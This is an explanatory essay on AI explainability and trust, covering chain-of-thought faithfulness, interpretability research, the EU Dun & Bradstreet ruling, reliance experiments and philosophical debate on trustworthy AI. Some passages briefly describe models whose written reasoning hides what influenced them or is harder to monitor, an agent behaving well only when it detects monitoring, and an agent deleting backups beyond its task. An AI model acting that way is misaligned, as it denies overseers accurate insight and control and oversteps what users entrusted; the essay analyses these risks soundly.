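Planted hints are also unusual, so these rates don't measure how often reasoning is unfaithful in ordinary use. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on standard test questions with nothing added. One sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument for each.

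The written steps are more trustworthy when the model needs them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task well without it, as is likely with a long calculation. But the paper also cites work showing that models often keep writing long after they have reached an answer. This makes written reasoning least reliable for quick judgements, which could include whether a loan application looks suspicious.

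### Looking inside the model

If a model's writing can't establish why it gave an answer, researchers can examine the numbers inside it. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to understand its models' mechanisms fully by identifying their components and how these work together. Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that a complete account has proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason for the change is that models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

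The team now works on tools for detecting specific problems in a model's internal activity, and on finding out why a model misbehaved in a particular incident. Some of these tools translate the activity into text. Lindsey considers them useful but not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

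*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, argues that neurons are easier to interpret than many researchers had concluded. Those researchers thought that neural networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes most of the confusion to that model's flawed design and to weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, almost all the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, where almost none had been before. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, believes that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, but presents this as a working hypothesis.

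If Cammarata is right, an investigator could trace a decision much more reliably than by asking the model. But a list of what thousands of neurons did would be no use to a refused applicant. Someone would still have to summarise it and decide what to leave out.

### What the law accepts as an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone company refused to give a woman, known in court papers as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets and said that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her showed very good credit, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal.

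The case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect them. It had decided in an earlier case, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

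An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula and a list of other scores calculated with it, so that she could check the company's account. The Court of Justice decided that a complex formula, or a description of every step, would not suffice because it would be neither concise nor intelligible. However complex the system is, the company must instead describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her personal data it used. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must also enable her to challenge the decision.

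The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, so good reasons that a company finds afterwards would not be enough. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the result Dun & Bradstreet had sent to CK, the company would have to explain how it had arrived at the profile used in the refusal.

The Court also suggested that the Austrian court could accept a counterfactual, telling CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. This is sensible because counterfactuals are easy to understand and an expert can check them. A company might try to mention income but not postcode, but it must also make clear which data it used. CK could then ask whether a different postcode would have changed the result, although the ruling does not specify which counterfactuals a company has to provide.

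A company that claims a trade secret must hand the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The ruling bars Austria from applying a general rule that trade secrets come first. This arrangement also helps with checking whether an explanation is faithful. CK can't verify an explanation by reading it, but an authority can demand whatever information it needs under the GDPR, which could include the results of running altered applications through the model.

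Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends the right to an explanation to many decisions that a human helps make. When an organisation uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the "main elements" of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. It would cover a loan officer's decision to refuse an applicant after reading a program's score, which may fall outside the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions.

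Article 86 doesn't specify how to identify the main elements of a decision. In the Shapley example, a bank could name either income or postcode as the main element and support its choice with a correct calculation. A regulator could limit this choice by requiring banks to state the reference population, or to report what happens when they change each characteristic in turn. The second requirement would also work for a bank that used a language model to assess applications. Postcode might never appear in the model's written reasoning, but the bank could rerun the application with a different postcode and see whether the answer changed.

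## Do explanations help people rely on the right outputs?

A doctor or a loan officer may make the same mistakes with an accurate explanation as without one. Many guidelines assume that openness leads to understanding, and understanding to trust. The High-Level Expert Group, for example, tied users' trust to explicability. The review *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* goes further, arguing that human oversight is superficial without explanations because people can't properly evaluate outputs they don't understand.

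Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. But misplaced trust doesn't help a hospital, which needs its doctors to follow a program when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers call this appropriate reliance.

### Why more trust can be no better

Suppose an app labels 100 moles as benign or malignant and gets 80 of them right. The table shows what a doctor does with the app's answers before and after it starts to explain them.

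| | App right (80 moles) | App wrong (20 moles) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows the app | 64 before, 72 after | 8 before, 16 after |
| Doctor overrules the app | 16 before, 8 after | 12 before, 4 after |

With explanations, the doctor follows the app 88 times instead of 72 but still makes 76 correct decisions. The doctor accepts twice as many of the app's mistakes. If those mistakes are missed melanomas, and needlessly overruling the app had only led to extra biopsies, the explanations have made patients worse off.

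More generally, let q be the share of the app's answers that are right. If explanations raise the share of right answers that the doctor follows by R, and the share of wrong answers that the doctor follows by W, the share of correct decisions changes by

q × R − (1 − q) × W.

In the example this is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0. If the explanations only made the doctor more compliant, so that R and W were both 0.1, accuracy would rise by six percentage points, because the app is usually right. An experiment can therefore find that explanations improve decisions even if they didn't help people work out which answers to doubt.

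### Readable models and overlooked mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone. People who saw a short formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so seeing it helped them understand the model. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of a more complex one, although they would have made better estimates on average by copying it.

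The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. When a later experiment added a warning that the flat was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared.

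Earlier studies had reported that explanations improve decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the programs in those studies were much more accurate than the people they advised, so participants could improve just by agreeing with the program more often. The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and programs were about equally good, and tested 1,626 people. The tasks were to judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive, and to answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

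On the beer reviews, the program was right 84% of the time and unaided people 82%. People who saw the program's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted reached 88%, and explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the program's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the program was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes themselves.

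### Explanations from language models

Language models usually justify their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, along with a model's response. Half of the responses were wrong. Some responses included an explanation, links to sources, or both.

| What the response contained | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
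|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often, while sources made them follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Without explanations or sources, people followed wrong answers more than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

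By the formula above, explanations raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points in this experiment, and sources raised it by about 8. If the model were right nine times in ten, and people followed its correct and incorrect answers as often as they did here, explanations would add about 9 points and sources about 7. A developer with an accurate model could therefore truthfully report that explanations improve decisions, even though explanations would also lead people to accept more of the model's mistakes.

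Explanations often increase people's confidence more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer related questions. After they read its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that neutral explanations made people more likely to follow predictions but no more accurate. More persuasive explanations seemed to have a weaker effect, so people don't accept just any argument.

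In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overruled 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations may only have made people more compliant, rather than improving their judgement, because the two effects were not reliably different, according to the paper.

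Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how people respond to written reasoning. Participants who had finished high school judged a model's answers to maths and science problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, most of which were too hard for them to solve. When they saw only the answer, they accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones. Adding an argument for the answer raised these figures to 74.0% and 58.0%. When the explanation argued both for and against the answer, they accepted 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones.

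Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures only partly support this, because people who read the full reasoning accepted 75.0% of the right answers but did not accept more of the wrong ones (54.0%). Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements by 25 people, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

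### Combining the experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Providing an explanation with the AI's output made no significant difference.

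Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) update their analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers generative AI and uses AI agents to find and read the studies. They find a similar pattern across 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. This time, people gained more from AI in experiments where it gave explanations.

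That last result is weaker than it sounds because it compares different experiments, which also varied in their tasks and participants. Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory and report it only for gains over people working alone. AI also helped people most when it performed better than they did alone, and people can then gain simply by agreeing with it more often.

In medicine, it is also hard to separate the effect of explanations from the effect of the AI's answers. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews studies of explanations for clinicians, and reports more trust in 24 of 33 assessments and better diagnoses in 23 of 34 studies. But one of the larger improvements, from 82.5% to 88.5% accuracy, came from AI assistance that included explanations, so the AI's answers may account for most of that gain.

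### When explanations do help

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports opposite results on two kinds of task. In one study, 27 people tried to work out the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although their confidence rose at that last step.

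In another study, 80 people answered LSAT questions with the help of an AI that was right on six out of ten. People who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, while those who also read its explanations scored 72.5%, better than the AI itself. When the AI was wrong, people who read its explanations still found the correct answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% without explanations. People given the human-written explanations from Bansal and colleagues' LSAT experiment scored only 55.5%. Each group had just 20 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

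The contrast probably arises because some answers are easier to check than to produce. A reader can check a written argument against a short passage and notice a gap, but after reading a description of a visual pattern, they may still have to solve most of the puzzle themselves. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* likewise cites research suggesting that explanations help mainly when they let people verify the output. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one response stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

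An explanation must also tell the person something useful that they didn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed the review experiments by Bansal and colleagues and found that the explanations gave people little new and useful information. Anyone who has read a beer review already knows which words in it are positive. In another experiment, where people tried to spot deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions.

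People who know the subject are better able to judge when to doubt an AI. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and an AI 73%, but people with the AI's help reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. But wrong suggestions can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

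### Alternatives to explaining

A program can show how confident it is instead of giving reasons. Bansal and colleagues found that this worked as well as explanations. In the study by Cohen and colleagues, it seemed to help people recover from the AI's mistakes on visual puzzles, though the difference could be due to chance. On the LSAT, the same study found it far less useful than explanations.

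Another option is to make people decide before they see the program's answer. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this, people who saw the formula were no longer worse at correcting the overpriced flat. But the puzzle solvers also answered first, and explanations still raised only their confidence. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that making people deliberate can reduce their reliance on wrong advice, but also that they like it less. A company that judges its product by user satisfaction might therefore remove a useful safeguard.

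Sources help only if people read them, and in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the model was wrong, participants who had clicked reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who hadn't, although those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Showing people arguments on both sides is also promising, but Bansal and colleagues found no significant benefit from explaining the two most likely answers.

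People can also learn from experience how much to rely on a program. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted their reliance on a language model after a few rounds if they learned the correct answer each time. Such feedback is rare outside experiments. A clinic gets laboratory results for the moles it removes, but it may never hear about a melanoma in a patient it sent home. Its doctors would therefore learn much more about false alarms than about missed cancers.

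The most radical alternative is to leave the person out of some decisions. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accepting the AI's answer whenever it clearly favoured one option, and the person's answer otherwise, would have solved 69.5% of the puzzles, compared with 60.5% for people who saw the AI's probabilities. Someone would have to decide how strongly the AI must favour an option before its answer is accepted, and a hospital or court might have good reasons to keep a person in charge even if that made decisions somewhat less accurate.

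### Whether people are owed an explanation

These experiments give a hospital little reason to expect that adding explanations to a program will help its doctors catch the program's mistakes, unless the doctors can check what they are told. The instrumental case for explanations, that they lead to better decisions, is stronger for people who have time to study a model. Because they had read the model's formula, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could invent a flat that it would overprice. An auditor could look for weaknesses in the same way, before a doctor or loan officer has to make a quick decision.

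Most of the participants were also judging reviews, flats or puzzles, not receiving decisions about themselves. Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* studied 103 students in an online course whose own essays had been graded by classmates. An algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh and lenient graders. Among students who got a lower grade than they expected, average trust was 3.02 on a scale from 0 to 6 when they saw only the grade. It was 3.72 when they also read how the adjustment worked, but 2.77 when they saw the original grades as well. Among students who got roughly the grade they expected, trust did not depend on how much information they saw.

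Kizilcec concludes that designers should disclose neither too little nor too much. That is sensible advice for building trust, but the study didn't measure whether the grades were fair. Students who saw the original grades trusted the system least, and they also had the most evidence to challenge it. A university that aimed only for trust would have a reason to withhold that evidence, even from students with a justified complaint.

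No experiment on trust or accuracy can settle whether a bank owes a refused applicant its reasons, because a duty based on respect doesn't depend on whether explanations improve decisions. But the experiments are relevant to how the bank should meet such a duty. A fluent paragraph about financial risk might persuade the applicant to accept a mistaken refusal, whereas they can check a specific figure, such as the monthly repayments the bank counted.

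## Can an AI system be trustworthy, or only reliable?

A doctor who uses a skin cancer app for long enough may learn when to follow it. Whether the app could also deserve the doctor's trust is a separate question, because most philosophers think trusting someone involves more than expecting them to perform. Companies and governments still usually call the kind of AI they want "trustworthy AI". If only people can be trustworthy, the name is a mistake, and some critics think it benefits the companies that sell AI.

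### Betrayal and disappointment

Baier distinguished trust from reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), at a time when philosophers had written little about trust. Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had overslept one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will. According to Baier, trusting people means depending on their good will. You let them get close enough to something you value to harm it, and you expect that they won't.

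The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells Katherine Hawley's example of a shelf that gives way under a vase. It would be inappropriate to feel betrayed by the shelf, but not by a friend who promised to look after the vase and then sold it.

People can also rely on someone they have stopped trusting. After a poisoning scare, customers may still buy food from the local shop because they know the owner wants to protect the shop's profits. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) gives a similar example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats women well only because he fears legal sanctions. His staff can rely on him while the law is enforced, but they would be unwise to trust him.

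### The case for saying only "reliable"

Ryan identifies five components of trust. A person who trusts someone else is confident that the other person will do something, believes them competent to do it, and is vulnerable if they don't. The trusted person must also be capable of betrayal, and must act out of good will or a sense of what they owe. Passengers can be confident in a self-driving car, believe it competent and be vulnerable to its mistakes. But the car doesn't care about them, and nobody can sensibly blame it for a crash. Ryan concludes that people can rely on the car but can't trust it, so it can't be trustworthy.

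Some theorists count any well-founded prediction that someone will perform as trust, which would mean we could trust a car. Ryan replies that we could then also trust the sexist employer.

Bryson (2018) argues in *AI & Global Governance* that trust is a relationship between peers, and that nobody should need to trust a machine. Engineers can measure how likely a program is to do its task and keep records of how they built it, and courts can hold its makers liable for any damage it causes. Companies sometimes object that learning systems are too complex for this. Bryson answers that the brains of bank employees are far harder to inspect than any program, yet societies have held banks accountable for centuries by requiring them to keep financial records.

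Both authors worry that calling a product trustworthy shifts responsibility from its makers to the product. If the car broke the passengers' trust, the manufacturer might claim that the company itself had not. Bryson warns that AI systems with legal personality would be "the ultimate shell company". Air Canada tried something similar in 2024, when it told a tribunal in British Columbia, in effect, that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about a refund. The tribunal held the airline liable.

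However, Air Canada didn't need the word "trustworthy" to try this, and neither Ryan nor Bryson gives evidence that the word makes courts or customers more forgiving. Patients who call a surgeon trustworthy can still sue the hospital. The risk is a good reason to write clear liability rules, but a weaker one for changing the vocabulary.

Some philosophers also dispute that trust requires good will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the objection that people seem to trust strangers without assuming those strangers wish them well. A confidence trickster also relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. Hawley's theory leaves out motives and defines trustworthy people as those who keep their commitments and don't take on more than they can manage. The objection to trustworthy AI can still hold under this theory, because a car can't make a commitment or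 answer for breaking one. The objection then rests on the car's inability to take responsibility, not on its lack of feelings.

### An ethicist's complaint from inside the Expert Group

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was a member of the High-Level Expert Group that wrote the guidelines. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. Only four of the 52 were philosophers. After the group published the guidelines, Metzinger called their guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy (article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Expert commentary*).

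Metzinger also accused industry of "ethics washing", which meant organising ethical debates to buy time and put off regulation. As evidence, he described what happened to the "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, the group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, to draft them, but the published guidelines contained none. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on text that the group also left out, expressed the same disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). Metzinger still thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject.

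The conceptual complaint and the political one are independent. A committee of philosophers could have used the same confused phrase sincerely, and companies could have weakened a text about "reliable AI" just as easily. The missing red lines are better evidence of industry's influence than the phrase is, although they don't show what anyone intended. Companies may have delayed regulation, but if they hoped to prevent it altogether, they failed, since the EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses.

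### Obligations that come with a function

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) agree that trustworthiness is more than reliability but deny that it requires a mind. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and argue that machines have obligations because they have functions. A heart, for example, ought to pump blood and is malfunctioning if it doesn't, even though it has no intentions.

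An artefact can get a function from its designer's intentions or from its history. Philosophers call the second kind an etiological function. For example, people still make knives partly because knives have cut things in the past and this benefited people. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-detection program designed to crash whenever it meets an ordinary tumour. The program does what its designer planned. But cancer-detection programs exist because they find tumours, so this one ought to find them too, and the obligation from history overrides the design. A developer therefore can't make a bad product trustworthy by setting a low goal for it.

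This account separates trustworthiness from mere predictability. An app that consistently misses nearly every melanoma on dark skin is predictable, but it doesn't do what such apps are for. The account also offers a reason for the long lists of properties that companies and governments publish. Simion and Kelp think a credit-scoring program should be explainable because applicants need to know how to improve their scores, while a diagnostic program may not need to be, since most patients couldn't follow the explanation. The radiologists who want patients to understand their diagnoses would disagree. The two sides are arguing about whether explaining is part of the program's function, so appealing to that function can't settle the matter.

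J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup objected that a system can fulfil its function and still do harm. YouTube's recommender, for example, is built to keep people watching, and might do so by promoting conspiracy theories. In *Trustworthy AI*, their reply to critics, Kelp and Simion accept that a recommender that did this would be trustworthy at keeping people watching. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member who promptly carries out the killings the boss orders. They argue that moral norms govern whether people should use the recommender but do not affect how trustworthy it is.

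The reply is consistent, but the gang member is trustworthy to the gang and not to its victims. Baier noted in the Tanner Lectures that members of a death squad may be wholly trustworthy to one another, and concluded that we should first check what the enterprise is. A viewer who hears that the recommender is trustworthy needs to know who can trust it and what they can trust it to do.

A system's function can also be unclear in the cases where people disagree about values. The hospital software that favoured white patients predicted costs accurately, but hospitals used it to find patients with complex needs. It met its obligations if it stayed on the market because it predicted costs, but not if it stayed because hospitals believed that it found the sickest patients. Someone has to choose between these descriptions before using the account to judge whether the software met its obligations.

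Another critic, Fei Song, argued that the account wrongly implies that machines can betray us. Kelp and Simion reply with another of Hawley's examples. If a colleague brings spare sandwiches to work every day, you may predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but you aren't entitled to them. Trust involves expecting something you are entitled to, and they argue that people can have such expectations of AI because norms govern how it should function. But "ought" can mean different things. When a lift ought to stop at the fourth floor and doesn't, it has fallen short of a standard without wronging anyone, and people complain to the building's owner.

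Kelp and Simion also point out that people say they trust a new car and distrust a neighbour's old wreck, and that doctors may refuse to use excellent diagnostic programs they don't trust. People do use the word in this loose sense, but evidence that a program finds tumours better than doctors do is a reason to use it, whether we call it trustworthy or reliable.

### Trust as confidence in a contract

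Alon Jacovi and colleagues avoid the problem of defining a machine's function by asking people to write down what they expect of it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines trust in an AI system as the belief that it will uphold a set of contracts, which are explicit statements of how it should behave. One contract might require correct answers, and others might concern privacy or fairness. Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. A doctor who trusts an app because its maker is famous may be right to expect good results, but that trust isn't warranted in this sense.

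Treating trust as a belief that a contract will be kept makes it testable. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) observes that this belief may have nothing to do with whether the contract will actually be kept, so researchers can measure belief and performance separately. Critics can also dispute the wording of the contract.

But a system can satisfy a bad contract. The program that calls every mole benign would meet a target of "accuracy above 90%" if more than 90% of the moles were benign. A developer could also promise very little. Simion and Kelp similarly object to Hawley's theory that if trustworthiness only means having no unfulfilled commitments, a self-driving car that never commits to taking anyone anywhere is perfectly trustworthy. Someone other than the seller therefore has to set the contract, or the hospital and its patients must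 at least be able to challenge it.

### When an update makes a new system

Contracts also have to last, and learning systems change. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, calls the full set of contracts a system must keep its trustworthiness profile. One entry might be "accuracy above 90%", and another might limit false positives to 7.5% in every demographic group. A second quantity, the trustworthiness level, measures how well the system is keeping its contracts at a given time. In Ferrario's simplest example, where accuracy is the only contract, the level is

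- 1 if accuracy is at least 90%,
- 0.5 if it is at least 70% but below 90%,
- 0 if it is lower.

A system's trustworthiness level can fall as the world changes, and engineers retrain the system to restore it. The level also depends heavily on the formula. In Ferrario's example, it would stay at 1 if accuracy fell from 99% to 91%, even though the system would make nine times as many mistakes, but it would halve if accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.9%. With several contracts, someone must also decide whether fairness can make up for lost accuracy, and by how much. Developers face the same choices when they combine metrics, so a trustworthiness level needs the same public defence.

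For Ferrario, a system remains the same one if it keeps its technical function, its profile and its level. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) applies this criterion to the Act's rule that a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before sale and another after a "substantial modification". Ferrario describes a program that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak that mainly affects older people, its maker retrains it overnight for a month, adds fairness constraints and changes the explanations it gives, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes. The maker insists it is the same system because its accuracy is stable, but many of the doctors disagree and want a new assessment.

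Ferrario sides with the doctors unless the original contracts had allowed for the changes, because the new constraints and explanations alter the profile. This is a sensible rule for deciding when to test again, but it is odder as an account of identity, since a system whose level falls would cease to exist and a worse one would replace it. Harmed patients would want to say that the same system had deteriorated and that its maker should have noticed.

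The Act is less clear about when two systems in use at the same time count as one. In Ferrario's example, the maker has sold the triage program to twelve hospitals. If each hospital modifies its copy, a good result at one may be weak evidence that the program works well at the other eleven.

### The people around the system

Bryson concludes that AI should help make institutions and people more trustworthy. Ryan agrees that institutions and people are the proper objects of trust. Customers rely on eBay's website to work, for instance, but they trust the company to deal with fraud. On this view, a patient who says "I trust the app" means, or ought to mean, that they trust the clinic that chose it and the regulator that approved it.

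Song's *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) combines reliance and trust, suggesting that people should trust the whole network around an AI system if its technology is reliable and the people involved are trustworthy. This approach keeps responsibility with people who can bear it. It would also be demanding for patients, who would have to judge a chain of organisations they have never dealt with.

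Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat a group unjustly even if every part of it is reliable or well-meaning. The hospital software comes close to this, since its cost predictions were accurate and nothing suggests that the hospitals meant to discriminate. A network therefore also needs someone who has the power to change it and who examines its effects on people, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

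### Agents that make promises

Most of this debate concerns programs that do one task. Ryan limits the argument to such narrow AI and treats anything more general as speculative. Agents built on language models can now work for hours on a loosely described job, choose their own steps and write down their plans. The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held in 1996 that we can only rely on machinery but can trust agents, "natural or artificial".

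The comparison with a shelf is less convincing when an AI system has discretion. Baier analyses trust as leaving something one values in another's care and giving them some freedom to decide how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple acts in an untrustworthy way, even if they mean well, because nobody entrusted the decoration to them. An agent that is asked to tidy a company's files and deletes the old backups makes the same mistake. Its users need to know whether it will recognise the limits of a job when nobody has spelled them out, and they can learn little about that from its record of success at fixed tasks.

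Motives also matter in practice. An agent that respects its limits only when it detects monitoring resembles the employer who behaves well for fear of the law. It may behave exactly like a better agent in every supervised test but differently when it works alone. Researchers can investigate this difference without settling whether the agent feels anything. "Good will" could then mean a stable tendency to protect the user's interests when nobody is checking. This is less than Baier meant, but more than reliability under supervision.

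An agent's statements about its own aims add less to its trustworthiness than they seem to. If a colleague wrote that they would finish by morning and wouldn't touch the payroll, they would be making a commitment and would have to answer for breaking it. An agent that writes the same thing has no money to pay damages, and Bryson argues that legal penalties deter people because people suffer from losing status, liberty or property, which machines don't. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer an assurance, the airline had to honour it. An agent's statement is still evidence of what it will do, but only as far as such statements have matched its conduct, and language models often leave out of their written reasoning what actually influenced them. Capable agents therefore weaken the part of Ryan's objection that concerns motives, but not the part about responsibility.

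### Three official definitions

Official bodies mostly do not address the philosophers' dispute. The Expert Group describes trustworthy AI as having three components and derives seven requirements from them. The US standards institute NIST listed characteristics of trustworthy systems in its 2023 framework for managing AI risks. In 2022, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defined trustworthiness for technical systems in general.

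| Body | What trustworthiness consists of | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Expert Group | Being lawful, ethical and robust | Which ethical demand gives way when two conflict |
| NIST | Being valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed | How much of each is enough |
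| ISO | The ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way | Whose expectations count |

A skin cancer app could satisfy one definition of trustworthiness and fail another. If it worked badly on dark skin, it would fail NIST's test of fairness. It could still meet a clinic's expectations under ISO's definition, if the clinic expected only shorter queues and could verify that it got them. Patients are stakeholders too, but ISO's definition doesn't cover what to do when they expect something different from the clinic.

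NIST, ISO and the Expert Group do not require good will for trustworthiness, and NIST counts reliability as part of it. Ryan's objection therefore has little force against NIST or ISO, which use the word as a technical label. It applies more directly to the Expert Group, which admits that people don't usually call machines trustworthy but applies the word to AI systems as well as to the people and processes around them.

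The AI Act also aims to promote trustworthy AI. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2024 that it does so by treating acceptable risk as if it were trustworthiness. Under the Act, the maker of a high-risk system must reduce its risks until the remaining risks are judged acceptable. But people exposed to a risk may have good reasons for distrust that this judgement doesn't address. Amsterdam's welfare applicants, for instance, had seen the Dutch government wrongly accuse thousands of parents of fraud. Laux and colleagues doubt that the EU can engineer public trust in this way, and warn that people may trust AI more or less than it deserves.

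No useful product is free of risk, so legislators have to set a standard of acceptable risk, but they could call it that instead of "trustworthiness". People would be more likely to ask who accepted a system's remaining risks if the law described those risks as acceptable rather than describing the system as trustworthy.

### How researchers use the word

Specialists don't agree on what "trustworthiness" means either. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, searched the proceedings of two leading AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, from 2018 to 2025. They screened 235 papers that used the word and kept the 43 that did more than call for trustworthiness. These papers fell into seven themes. Some tied trustworthiness to transparency, audits, fairness, technical robustness or regulation. Others studied how people respond to machines that seem human, or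 borrowed models of trust from research on organisations.

Mehrotra and colleagues also compared the papers with the dimensions in ISO's standard. Transparency appeared in 21 of the 43 papers, and accountability and explainability in 12 each. Safety and reliability appeared in only three each, even though philosophers debate whether trustworthiness is anything more than reliability. Engineers who work on reliability may publish elsewhere or use other words, so the count describes two conferences, not the whole field.

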